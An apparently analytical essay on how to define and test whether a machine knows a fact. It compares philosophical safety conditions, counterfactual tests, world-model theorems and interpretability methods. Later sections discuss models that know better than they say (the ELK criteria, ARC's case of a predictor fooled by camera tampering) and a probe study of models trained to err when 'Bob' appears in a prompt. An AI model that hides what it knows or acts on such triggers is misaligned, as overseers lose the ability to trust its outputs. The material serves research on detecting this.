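Requiring justification as well as safety does not solve the problem. According to 3:16 AM's *A Landscape of Tensions*, John Hawthorne argues that someone could have a safe but unjustified belief in p and a justified but unsafe belief in q. A belief in "p or q" inferred from these would be safe and justified, but it still wouldn't seem to be knowledge.

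### Knowledge that could easily have been error

*Luminosity and the safety of knowledge* (Neta and Rohrbaugh, 2004) challenges the claim that safety is necessary for knowledge, whether or not it is sufficient. In its example, someone drinks a glass of pure water next to a person who has just won a lottery. The winner very nearly lost, and if they had, they would have spitefully put a tasteless toxin in the glass. The drinker would have noticed nothing and falsely believed that the water was pure. The drinker's actual belief is therefore unsafe, but they still seem to know that the water is pure.

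Juan Comesaña's 2005 counterexample also takes place at a fork. Andy is giving a Halloween party at a house that is hard to find, so he has asked Judy to stand at a crossroads and tell people to take the left road. He doesn't want Michael to come. If Judy sees Michael, she is to send him left as well and then phone Andy, who will move the party to a house down the right road. One guest nearly comes dressed as Michael but decides against it at the last moment. Judy tells this guest to go left, and the party is there.

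The guest seems to know where the party is. But if the guest had chosen a different costume, they would have formed the same belief on Judy's word, and it would have been false. The belief is also insensitive if that is the closest possibility in which the party is not on the left.

One possible reply is that this world is not very close, since the guest would have had to dress as Michael, Judy would have had to fall for the disguise and phone Andy, and Andy would have had to move the party. But how close the world is depends on details of the case that Comesaña could change.

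In *Knowledge Under Threat*, Bogardus argues more convincingly that a person can be at risk of error just before forming a belief and still form it safely. The danger from the costume has passed by the time the guest speaks to Judy, and the danger to the water has passed once the neighbour has won. Bogardus nevertheless rejects safety because of a case where the danger lasts until the belief forms. An extremely accurate clock hangs near a radioactive isotope that could decay at any moment and freeze the clock at 8:22. The isotope hasn't decayed when Smith looks at the clock at 8:22 and correctly concludes that it is 8:22.

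Defenders of safety can also say that the method would have been different. Williamson holds that drinking pure water and drinking doctored water are different bases for the belief that the water is pure, even if the drinker can't tell them apart. Fernando Broncano-Berrocal similarly answered Bogardus by arguing that safety must hold the method fixed, and that features of the outside world help determine which method it is. *Yes, Safety is in Danger* (Bogardus and Marxen 2013) raised four objections to this defence.

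This argument may prove too much. If doctored water provides a different basis for belief, perhaps a fake barn does too, and the fakes around a real barn would no longer make beliefs about it unsafe. But if Comesaña's guest knows where the party is, a tester who finds that a system would have failed in slightly different circumstances has not shown that it lacked knowledge in the actual ones.

### Truths that could not have been false

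In Pritchard's example, Mathema uses a calculator to work out 12 × 13 and believes its answer, 156. Unknown to him, the calculator is broken and produces answers at random. He doesn't know the answer, but his belief is safe on Sosa's version of the condition, because 12 × 13 = 156 in every possible world and so there is no close world where he believes it falsely. Sensitivity doesn't exclude the belief either, because it depends on what he would believe if 12 × 13 were not 156, and there is no possible world where that is so. Nozick accepted that sensitivity could not be a condition for knowing necessary truths.

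The same problem affects facts that could have been otherwise, but not easily. Suppose the guesser formed a belief to match each toss. The depot could not easily have been elsewhere, so the belief that it is on the left would be true in every close world where the guesser held it. The definition of safe action has to cover whatever the mechanism makes S do, because a definition that covered only left turns would count the guesser's action as safe.

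For beliefs, the usual way to repair the safety condition is to count errors about other propositions. Mathema's calculator could easily have shown 157, and he would have believed that. Zhao sets out the main versions in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*. In Pritchard's, every belief that S forms on the same basis in nearby worlds must be true. Williamson's requirement covers beliefs in propositions close to p, formed on a basis close to the actual one.

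Which propositions a safety condition should cover is hard to decide. In a case from Sven Bernecker, Mia asks a customer in a soccer bar how a match ended, and he correctly tells her that it was a tie. The fans there are reliable about who won but often wrong about scores, and this one could easily have given her a wrong score instead. Mia seems to know that the match was a tie, even though she could easily have formed a false belief by trusting him. A defender of the safety condition might say that the exact score answers a different question, or that hearing "it was a tie" is a different basis for belief from hearing a score.

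Zhao doubts that any such choice will work, because two similar cases seem to require opposite choices. In one, Roger's friend Novak works for the British intelligence service MI6 and is reliable about everything except whether it keeps artificially stimulated brains in vats. Novak wrongly believes that it does and, to hide this, tells Roger that it doesn't. Roger's belief is true only because Novak was both mistaken and lying. But no nearby world has the technology, and Novak is reliable on other topics, so it is difficult to find a false belief that Roger could easily have formed. One candidate is the belief that Novak meant what he said.

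Stella is a creationist who teaches evolution because she thinks teachers should present what the evidence supports. She prepares her lessons from reliable sources, and her school requires her to pretend she believes them. Her pupils seem to know what she teaches them about human evolution, but they too could easily have formed a false belief, namely that she believes what she said. If this kind of error counts against safety, the pupils' belief about evolution is unsafe, and if it doesn't, Roger's belief is safe.

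The obvious difference is that Stella's statements are true because she consulted good sources, while nothing comparable explains why Novak's is true. Since this difference concerns what explains the truth of the beliefs, a safety theorist would have to turn it into a principled rule about which bases are the same or which propositions are close. Zhao argues that nobody has yet found a rule that gives the right verdict in both cases.

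### How to describe the method

Many of these replies depend on how broadly the method is described. To defend Peg's knowledge, Adams and Clarke describe her method narrowly, as recognizing the look of a red barn. To deny Mathema knowledge, a safety theorist needs a broader description, such as believing whatever the calculator shows, because if his method were "believing the calculator when it shows 156 for 12 × 13", he could not have gone wrong. The *generality problem* is the problem of finding a principled level of description.

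Whether a driver's arrival was safe also depends on how we describe its mechanism. Suppose the factory set a fixed driver at random. If the mechanism is "turn left", today's arrival was safe. If it is "turn whichever way the factory chose", the driver could easily have had the opposite setting, so its arrival was no safer than the guesser's.

The verdict on the table driver also depends on how its mechanism is described. Its turn is sensitive if the mechanism is "find the matching photograph and make the paired turn", but not if it is "turn left when the sign matches photograph 17". If the depot had been on the right and the driver had still used the second mechanism, the sign would have been misleading and the driver would have turned left. The sign reader's turn is also insensitive if its mechanism is "turn left when the arrow points left".

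Nozick answered that two methods differ only if the believer could tell them apart, which doesn't help with a cart that has no point of view. Williamson rejects this restriction and describes methods so narrowly that seeing a dachshund and seeing a wolf are different bases for belief. One reason is that a person who backs slowly away from a pencil on a desk will at some point no longer be able to see what it is, without noticing when that happens. Errors made from across the room should not count against what the person knew at the desk.

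Williamson also denies that safety gives a method for deciding who knows what. Whether two cases are similar enough depends partly on whether we are inclined to say the person knows. This dependence is reasonable if the aim is to describe the structure of knowledge, starting from cases people already recognize. But it makes safety little help to someone like Flint, who wants to find out what an unfamiliar machine knows.

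With a machine, a tester may at least be able to identify the part that chooses the turn and decide in advance which signs and forks to test it on. The result would hold only for that range of conditions, but other people could check it without first agreeing on whether the machine knows anything.

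## Success across counterfactual environments

Someone who can run a machine as often as they like can test it in other environments. A counterfactual environment is one that a system is not in but could be placed in for testing. Safety covers only close worlds, but a tester can choose environments that differ from the actual one by any amount. In Flint's kidnapping test, the tester looks for environments where a system does worse because of what it has already learned. Most other proposals of this kind count success in many environments in a system's favor.

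### Moving a system in the middle of a task

In one of a series of examples leading up to the test, *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* considers a computer that can transmit to a satellite only once, and plots the computer's expected success against the satellite's possible positions. The line is fairly flat at first, because the computer has a good chance of finding the satellite wherever it is. By the time the computer has estimated the satellite's position and is about to transmit, the line has a sharp peak at that position, because the message would reach the satellite there but miss it anywhere else.

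Learning has therefore made the computer's success depend more on how the world is. Flint finds this counterintuitive, since people usually think knowledge makes them more flexible. But the computer has to commit to one position to transmit, and if its observations were good, that position is the right one.

Even knowledge that makes someone more flexible can make them less successful in some environments. Flint imagines a young adult who leaves a community that bans technology and struggles to find food, housing and health care until a stranger explains how to use a search engine. This person now copes far better in most situations, but worse in any world where search engines give wrong information, because they now rely heavily on search engines, whose accuracy made no difference to them before. Flint adds that a search engine can be wrong in far more ways than it can be right.

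The test comes from an example with three go-karts. The first uses a camera to estimate the shape of each bend and plans its turn. Suppose someone freezes the world as this kart enters a right-hand bend and swaps in a left-hand one. The kart needs a few observations to register the change, and by then it is partly committed to turning right, so it takes the left-hand bend worse than if it had approached that bend normally.

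The second kart drives straight until it bumps into a wall, makes a small correction and carries on. The swap makes no difference to it, because it would have driven straight into the wall of either bend. The third kart drives the same way but also records all its sensor data on a hard drive. It holds more information about the track than the planning kart, which made it a counterexample to Flint's earlier definition of knowledge in terms of mutual information. But the swap makes no difference to it either, because nothing on the drive affects its steering.

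Flint generalizes from this. Let a system run in one environment for a while, then move it without warning into another, and compare its performance there with what it would have achieved by starting there. Repeat this for many environments similar to the original. If V(e′) is how well the system does when it starts in e′, and V(e → e′) is how well it does in e′ after a sudden move from e, its score is

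average over e′ of [V(e′) − V(e → e′)].

The further a system systematically falls short after being moved to a different environment, the more knowledge it had accumulated about its original one. The planning kart gets a positive score, and the other two get zero.

However, a score of zero is weak evidence of ignorance, because the test detects only commitments that take time to undo. A driver who can see the depot from the road would steer towards its new position if someone moved it, and so would score about zero. Yet this driver knows where the depot is at least as well as someone who read a sign a minute ago.

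### The map on the sinking ship

Flint rejected the test as a complete definition because a ship that sinks with its map is a counterexample. Nobody ever steers by the map, so moving the ship to a different coast would not reveal any loss of performance, and the test would imply that there was no knowledge on board.

One might reply that the ship could have survived. In a comment, Flint tries to block this reply by supposing that the ship is unknowingly sailing into a storm that is certain to destroy it. That rules out appeals to what could easily have happened, but a tester who can choose remote environments could still imagine calm weather and a captain with a reason to return along the same coast. A ship with the map would do better there than one without it.

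But if possible use is enough, the data-recording kart may have knowledge too. A reader of *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* pointed out that someone could take the recorder out of the kart and find accurate sensor readings, just as someone could have boarded the ship and found an accurate map. The reader suggested that the two cases differ only in degree, since a helmsman can use a map almost at once, while a driver would first have to compute the shape of the track from the raw readings.

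Another commenter tried to define knowledge relative to a possible user, proposing that a parchment holds knowledge of a coastline for a helmsman to the extent that he can make his steering depend on the coastline by looking only at the parchment. If he uses it, he will reach a village on time from a wider range of situations than he would without it. Seeing the coast would help him a lot if he had no parchment, but little if he had one. The commenter did not manage to extend this definition from a helmsman who uses the parchment to one who merely could, because a helmsman with no wish to visit that coast would ignore it.

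This approach suits the map, which was meant for someone else to read. It suits Flint's robot vacuum cleaner less well, because the worry there was what the vacuum itself might do with a model of human psychology, and a clever human could extract such a model from videos alone.

### Moving the depot

Flint did not apply the kidnapping test to a fork, so the calculation here is this report's own. Each cart passes the sign, which points left, and the guesser tosses its coin. Before the cart can change course, someone moves the depot to the right-hand road. Each driver's score is its chance of success if the depot had been on the right and the sign had pointed right from the start, minus its chance after the move.

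| Driver | On the right from the start | Moved to the right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign reader | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Table driver with a photograph of the right-pointing sign | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fixed driver | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guesser whose coin landed heads | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Guesser whose coin landed tails | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Guesser, averaged over both tosses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The test detects the reflex, since the fixed driver does no worse when the depot moves. It cannot distinguish the table driver from the sign reader, because both would have turned right if the sign had pointed right, and both have committed to turning left by the time the depot moves.

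The guesser in the original example tossed heads, so it gets half the sign reader's score. The coin committed it to the left as firmly as the arrow committed the sign reader, and the test counts a commitment regardless of what produced it. Averaging over both tosses removes this undeserved credit. Including the environment where the depot stays on the left also removes it, provided the two environments have equal weight. The guesser who tossed heads scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 in that environment, which cancels its 0.5 from the environment where the depot is on the right. The sign reader averages (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 across the two. But if the tester gives the environment with the right-hand depot a weight of w, the guesser's score becomes w − 0.5, which is positive whenever w is more than 0.5.

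The fixed driver's score of 0 also depends on when "the start" is. In the version where an engineer looked at a map and set the driver to turn left, the score is 0 if the start comes after the engineer has finished. If the start comes before the engineer looked, the score is 1 − 0 = 1, the same as the sign reader's, because with the depot on the right the engineer would have set the driver to turn right and it would have succeeded. The experienced person who no longer reads the sign gets a 1 or a 0 for the same reason. An earlier start also raises the score of the haulage firm that bought and sorted carts, but not the score of the cart itself. If the depot had always been on the right, the firm would have scrapped this cart and kept only those that turn right.

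### Systems that would adapt

How much of a system's history to include also matters in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The definition is meant to exclude accidental success. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water very well, but it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets a price to maximize its profit would probably set a different one if it learned that its customers cared more about price.

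Their simplest worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy and it ends up on the side it chose with a probability of only 0.75. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with a probability of

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

If the probability of cheese on the right falls to 0.1, going right succeeds with probability 0.3 and going left with probability 0.7. A mouse that learns of this change over repeated trials will start going left, which is evidence that it had been going right *because* that was the way to get cheese. Moving the cheese without warning in a single trial would provide no such evidence, since the mouse would have no opportunity to adapt.

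Kenton and colleagues distinguish early changes, made before a system settles on its policy, from late changes, made afterwards. Their definition of an agent uses only early changes. Flint's test can be restated as subtracting performance after a late change from performance after an early one.

A thermostat will not adapt if someone converts the heater it controls into a cooler, so on this account it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. They say the same of most policies produced by reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. Once training has ended and the policy is fixed, it would adapt only in combination with its training process. The same reasoning applies to the fixed driver and its engineer.

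This would be too strict as a condition on knowledge. A sign-reading program with a fixed policy would keep following arrows even if the town began to point its signs away from depots, so without its programmers it is not an agent in this sense, yet it still seems to know where today's depot is. The definition of an agent helps more with the first clause of bare success, which requires that S has the goal. If having a goal takes this kind of adaptability, the fixed driver on its own has no goal, and its arrival is no counterexample. But then the sign-reading program has no goal either, and an observer at the depot gate could not tell whether any driver met the first clause.

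### Doing well in many environments

In Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), breadth of success is the whole of the definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An environment sends the agent observations and rewards, and the agent responds with actions. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for most.

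The definition handles reflexes well, as a game from the same paper illustrates. A player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which wins half the games, so a player who does this by reflex does as well as anyone can. But if each coin lands heads nine times out of ten, guessing "one" wins only 18% of the time, while a player who notices the bias and switches to "two" wins 81%. Legg and Hutter make a similar point about chess. If the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

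A finite lookup table can still come as close as anyone likes to the score of any agent, however intelligent. Legg and Hutter treat an agent as a function from histories to actions and leave open how it works, so a lookup table counts as one. A table can copy any agent for the first T rounds and then act arbitrarily. Rewards are never negative and their total is limited, so the reward that the table forgoes shrinks towards zero as T grows.

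It would also be hard to turn Υ into a test of whether a system knows a particular fact. An excellent learner that has not yet reached the fork would score very highly without knowing where the depot is. Legg and Hutter say about knowledge itself only that information which nobody can use effectively for a number of purposes is perhaps mere "data". This would exclude the readings on the third go-kart's hard drive, at least while they stay there, and might exclude the fixed driver's setting, which serves only one purpose.

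### Recovering a model from a policy

A more recent theorem connects breadth of success with particular facts. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that if a policy achieves a wide enough range of goals, an observer can use it to reconstruct how its environment works. They assume the following:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, and always sees which state it is in.
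- An action a in state s leads to state s′ with a probability P that does not change over time.
- A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state eventually and another immediately afterwards, or a choice between several such sequences. The number n is the goal's *depth*.
- The agent doesn't act at random, and its chance of achieving any goal of depth n or less is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

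The policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each probability P, and its error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.07 if the agent achieves goals of depth 101 as well as possible (δ = 0), and at most 0.1 if it does only half as well (δ = 0.5).

The proof uses the agent's choices between pairs of bets. Suppose that steering left at an icy junction takes a cart left with an unknown probability p. The agent will make ten attempts, and its first action commits it to one of two goals: that at most r attempts take the cart left, or that more than r do. If p is 0.7, there is a 35% chance that six or fewer attempts take it left and a 62% chance that seven or fewer do. The best agent therefore bets on "more than r" when r is 6 or lower, and on "at most r" when r is 7 or higher. An observer who sees the agent switch at 7 can infer that p is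 between about 0.65 and 0.74 without watching any of the attempts.

Long-term goals are essential to this. Richens and colleagues also proved that one can infer nothing about the probabilities from the policy of an agent that is good only at goals one step ahead. Such an agent may need to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work. In their experiments, on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every trained agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered probabilities still shrank at roughly the rate the theorem would suggest as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

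The theorem improves on the good regulator theorem of 1970, which supposedly showed that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that a policy that takes the same action in every state could count as a "model" in that theorem. The fixed driver would be a model of the road in this sense.

But a large enough lookup table satisfies the new theorem too, because the theorem is about the policy, which is only a rule for what to do given a goal and a history. If a table stores the action the agent would take for each goal and history, the same bets reveal the same probabilities. The table can be finite, since the theorem tolerates some failures and very long histories are rare. The recovery procedure uses only the agent's first action on a small set of goals. For 20 states, 5 actions and 50 attempts per bet, it needs about 20 × 5 × 20 × 50 = 100,000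 first actions, and a list of these would contain enough information to reconstruct the environment.

Richens and colleagues write that they have proved that a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan, and that they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows. Containing a model in this sense is a weak requirement. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the term *world model* is ambiguous, and people can regard even a policy for choosing actions as implicitly containing one.

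*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) notes that an observer must also know that the policy performs well. Without that knowledge, the 100,000 first actions are a string of choices with no known connection to the environment. Someone could have filled in the list by tossing coins, and the theorem would still apply in the extremely unlikely event that the choices were good enough.

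An agent also needs to learn less to achieve new goals than to adapt to new environments. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a model of what causes what. An agent that faces only new goals may not need such a model for things that always occur together. If the arrows always match the depots and the agent cannot turn the signs itself, it can achieve all its goals without having learned whether the arrow depends on the depot or the depot on the arrow. It would need to know this to cope with pranksters who turn the signs.

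### What success leaves open

Several papers from 2026 relax the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. It also shows that, for agents that don't act at random, goals with just two alternatives are enough. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) extracted accurate models from agents that had learned only four goals with a simulated jointed arm. Agents that performed better tended to contain more accurate models.

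Oddly, Cifuentes's extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. After placing its bet, such an agent can do no better than wander at random, so it needs the probabilities only for its first action. It may achieve its goal without ever finding out. Cifuentes adds that if the goals concerned what the agent observes rather than the real state of the world, such an agent could act perfectly without a model.

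Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether real agents could be as reliable as the theorem requires. In *World Models in Pieces*, they consider imperfect policies that depend only on the goal and the current state. For any failure rate below 100%, each of these policies fails more often than that on some sufficiently deep goal. Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. At a goal depth of 100, this guarantees an error of at most 0.67 percentage points for certified transitions, compared with 5.31 under the earlier bound.

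They tried this in a maze with 625 states. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when they put both where they had certified its transitions, but it often went round in circles when they put a pen and paper in uncertified places. This is a sensible way to describe what a machine has learned, for the same reason it made sense to ask which of a wasp's actions depend on which facts. However, their procedure needs the true probabilities, or good estimates of them, to decide what to certify. Lu and colleagues also show that where an agent performs badly, its behaviour may fit a model that differs from the real environment. So an observer who doesn't already understand the environment may be unable to tell which parts the agent has got right.

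In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) replaces the requirement that an agent be competent at every goal with the requirement that it perform well on average over a chosen set of tests. What the agent must represent then depends on the tests, because it doesn't need to make distinctions that never affect its score. If one of two answers is almost always correct, an agent that always gives that answer can do very well. Nayebi therefore has to assume that each answer is clearly the better one reasonably often.

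### Who chooses the environments

Nayebi's assumption would exclude the fixed driver only if enough of the test forks have the depot on the right. If the depot is on the left at 99% of the forks, the fixed driver looks almost as good as the sign reader. If the depot is on the left at 50%, the same driver looks no better than the guesser.

Legg and Hutter avoid choosing environments by hand by giving simpler ones more weight. But they measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, which depends on the programming language. A language could have a one-word command for a town where all depots are on the left, which would give that town a large weight. No general method can compute these lengths, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. *Measuring Intelligence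 through Games* (2011) points out that one can apply it to a smaller class of environments, but then somebody has to choose the class.

Including every environment would be a mistake, because people fail in strange enough ones. In a town where every sign points away from the depot, someone who follows signs will never arrive, and would do better choosing directions at random. The person who learned to use a search engine would fail in a world of false search results. For almost any way of learning about the world, one can invent an environment where it fails. These failures are no reason to deny that people in ordinary towns know where the depot is.

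Excluding any environment where a system's source of information has broken down could also excuse the fixed driver, whose habit breaks down when the depot is on the right. A better rule might be to vary the fact in question while leaving intact whatever normally connects the system to that fact. When the depot moves, a working sign changes with it and the sign reader follows, but nothing on the road connects the fixed driver to the depot. This rule is close to sensitivity with the method held fixed, and it leaves the same doubt about the experienced person who no longer looks at the sign. To apply it, a tester also has to find out what the connection is, which may mean examining the system's insides or its history.

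A firm that buys carts can simply test them on the roads they will use, weighting each road by how often they will use it. The score then predicts deliveries, whether or not it measures knowledge.

That approach works less well for ARC's guarded diamond, because people cannot grade the cases that matter most, those where the video fools them.

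## Requiring that an inner state explain the success

Another way to repair the definition is to require that the system succeed *because* something inside it corresponds to the fact. In ARC's vault example, suppose some part of the predictor registers that a thief has tampered with the camera, and the forecast is accurate because of that part. There is then a much better case for saying that the predictor knows about the tampering. An engineer who can't tell whether a forecast is true can still examine how the model produced it.

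### The criteria in the ELK report

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues list seven features that together strongly suggest a model knew better than it said. The features apply when a model answers A to a question about some real thing Z, but the right answer is A′. Four of them rule out misunderstandings: the question is clearly about Z, the two answers are very different, people roughly understand how Z affects what they observe, and the model understands how people talk about Z.

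The other three concern the model's success, measured by its *loss*, a number that is higher when the model's outputs are worse and that training is meant to reduce. The table splits each of the three into parts.

| What has to hold | Kind of condition |
|---|---|
| Z matters to the loss: if Z had been different, the relative loss of different outputs would have been very different | Modal |
| Some feature of the computation correlates robustly with Z | Modal, if "robustly" covers cases that have not occurred |
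| That correlation is causally responsible for the model's lower loss | Causal |
| On this input, the outputs do much better than they would have done if A had been the better answer | Modal |
| They do better because of the same feature | Causal |

The fourth row's comparison resembles the kidnapping test, since it keeps the output the same but changes the fact. It excludes very little without the fifth row, because the guesser's left turn also did better than it would have if the depot had been on the right.

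Christiano and colleagues offer the list as strong evidence of knowledge and say that the criteria are not necessary conditions. Nor do they treat them as a definition. They can imagine a case that meets every criterion although the model intuitively didn't know, and until someone solves the problem, they leave the final verdict to human judgment. A counterexample would therefore not refute anything they claimed. It would refute a definition built from their criteria, which might go like this:

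> **Explained success.** S knows F if S meets the three conditions for bare success and these three:
> 4. some state R inside S correlates robustly with whether F is true;
> 5. S succeeds as often as it does because of that correlation; and
> 6. R made S do A on this occasion.

### Shots that hit because of skill

Philosophers had already developed a similar idea for human knowledge. Ernest Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it is accurate *because* it is adroit. If one gust blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. Sosa holds that knowledge is apt belief. John Greco holds that people who know something deserve credit for being right, because they are right through their own ability.

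In *Knowledge-How and Cognitive Achievement*, Carter and Pritchard argue that this account is too weak in some cases and too strong in others. An archer who happens to shoot in the one calm moment between freak gusts hits the target because of her skill, although she could easily have missed. Similarly, someone who looks at a real sheep among fakes correctly believes it is a sheep because of good eyesight. Carter and Pritchard deny that this belief is knowledge, but Sosa accepts that such beliefs can be knowledge of a basic kind.

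Jennifer Lackey objects that the account denies people knowledge they plainly have. A visitor arriving at a Chicago railway station asks a passer-by the way to the Sears Tower, and the passer-by, who knows the city very well, gives perfect directions. The visitor now knows the way, but most of the credit belongs to the passer-by. The visitor still needs some ability, such as not asking obvious tourists and not believing ridiculous answers, as Carter and Pritchard point out about a similar case. Greco could lower the amount of credit that knowledge requires, but that would make it harder to exclude people who are right by luck.

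Pritchard avoids this problem by requiring that the belief be safe and that the person's own abilities contribute significantly to its safety, though they need not be the main reason for it. The person looking at the sheep fails the safety condition, Temp fails the ability condition, and Lackey's visitor meets both.

The sign reader depends on whoever put up the sign, much as the visitor depends on the passer-by. The table driver also depends on whoever paired photographs with turns in the table. If Pritchard is right, this dependence doesn't by itself show that either driver lacks knowledge.

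### What the causal clause lets through

Explained success excludes the guesser because its record of the toss, which made it turn left, doesn't correlate with where depots are. The fixed driver's setting never changes, so it can't correlate with anything at the forks this cart meets. But settings could correlate with depot locations across different carts if an engineer looked at a map before setting each one. Someone applying the fourth clause has to decide whether to look for a correlation across one cart's forks or across different carts.

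These clauses don't rule out every lucky success. If a passer-by stood the fallen sign up facing a random way, the driver still turned left because its sign reader read the arrow. That reading correlates with the depot's position at most forks, and the correlation explains the driver's good record. The driver therefore meets all six clauses, although its success today was a coincidence. Sosa can say that the driver arrived because the sign happened to face the right way, not through its own skill. A definition that used only the weaker causal clauses would also need a safety condition.

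The word "inside" also needs a careful definition. Christiano and colleagues imagine that Alice asks Bob for the capital of France and he says "Paris". Normally he says this because he knows the answer. But suppose someone has replaced the relevant part of his brain with a tiny machine that computes the answer and makes his neurons produce the word. They say it would then be wrong to explain his answer by what he learned in school. A state inside Bob's head corresponds to the fact and explains his success, but it seems to be the machine's state rather than his.

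The table driver meets every clause without any such trick. Today's sign matches photograph 17, which shows an arrow pointing left, and a sign pointing right would have matched a different photograph. The match correlates with the depot's location, that correlation explains the driver's success, and the match made the driver turn left. Anyone who agrees with Block that merely searching through memory involves no thought may therefore want stricter criteria.

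### Changing the state to see what happens

Showing that a state correlates with a fact is easier than showing that it causes the success. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a fact from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing an input. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* trained models to make systematic errors whenever the word "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then scored how well their internal states separated right answers from wrong ones. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in this score between prompts that led to truthful answers and prompts that didn't, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it.

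These results show that the models usually carried information about the right answer even when they gave a wrong one, but not that this information affected the output. It might have had no effect, like the readings on the hard drive in Flint's third go-kart.

To find out, an engineer can change the activations. Suppose the sign reader is a network, and a probe has found a state R that takes the value "left" or "right". The engineer could try three things:

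- Show the driver a sign pointing left, but overwrite R with its value from a sign pointing right. If the cart now turns right, R can control the turn.
- Leave R alone and replace the other activations with ones recorded at other signs. If the cart turns the same way as before, R is enough to settle the turn.
- Run the driver at many forks, each time giving R the value it had at another fork chosen at random. This preserves how often R says "left" but destroys its correlation with the depot.

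The third test bears most directly on the causal clause. If half the depots are on the left, the driver's success rate falls from 100% to 50%. If 90% are on the left, it falls only to

0.9² + 0.1² = 82%,

so the correlation seems to contribute much less, although the driver hasn't changed. The choice of test environments matters here too.

An engineer can also misread the results. If the network stores a second copy of the fact elsewhere, overwriting R might change nothing, even though R normally contributes to the turn. Overwriting R can also produce combinations of activations that never occur in ordinary use, and the driver's behaviour in such a state may reveal little about how it usually works.

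The table driver passes these tests. If the engineer replaces its match with a photograph of a sign pointing right, it turns right.

### One state for many goals

One stronger requirement is that the state R be able to guide action towards many goals. A person who has read the sign can turn left, but they can also give directions, find the depot when coming back along the other road, or avoid it if they want to. Legg and Hutter similarly called information with too few uses mere "data".

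But a bigger table can meet this requirement. If the driver has 1,000 photographs and 20 goals, its designer could list a response for each pairing of photograph and goal, for 20,000 entries in all. Matching a single photograph would then provide a response for each of the 20 goals.

A stricter version would also require different signs to lead to a common state. The driver could have one table that sorts the photographs into "depot on the left" and "depot on the right", and another that gives a response to either result for each goal. That takes only

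1,000 + 2 × 20 = 1,040

entries. A radio message about the depot could set the same middle state without any photograph. This driver still only looks things up, but its middle state seems to be about the depot, while the single table's match is about what a sign looks like. I would be more willing to credit it with knowledge.

The problem with requiring many uses is that people can know facts that are of little use to them. Carter and Pritchard describe a boy whose father tells him that faulty wiring burned down their house. The boy knows the cause, but he doesn't understand why the house burned down, because he has no real idea how wiring could start a fire. He can repeat what his father said, but he couldn't use it to make the next house safer. The requirement may therefore fit understanding better than knowledge. It also needs a threshold, and there is no obvious number of goals at which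 to set it.

### A compact computation

Another demand is that the system should reach its answers by a short computation and not by storing each one. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) offers a way to compare explanations of a network's behaviour. It counts, in bits,

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

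ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight yes-or-no inputs, which outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, each output could have gone either way, so the total is 256 bits. Someone might then notice that the final gate is an OR, which outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs. Pointing this out costs 1 bit, and the total falls to

1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 107 bits.

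A closer look shows that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so the final gate always computes "X or not X". Specifying this pattern takes 23 bits and nothing surprising remains, so the total is 23 bits.

Specifying each entry separately in a table of left and right turns for 1,000 photographs takes 1,000 bits. The rule "turn the way the arrow points" accounts for the same turns much more briefly, and its length stays the same for a million photographs. But that rule describes how somebody filled in the table, not what the table driver does at a fork.

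Requiring a compact computation would exclude the table driver, but also much ordinary knowledge. No short rule gives the capital of every country, so people who know the capitals have to store them more or less one by one. ARC likewise accepts a lookup table as a good enough explanation of how a network memorizes facts if no other explanation has lower total surprise. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) also allows that some weights may have no explanation beyond training having tuned them to match an average in the data. A defender of compactness could limit the requirement to facts that follow a rule, as the meanings of arrows do.

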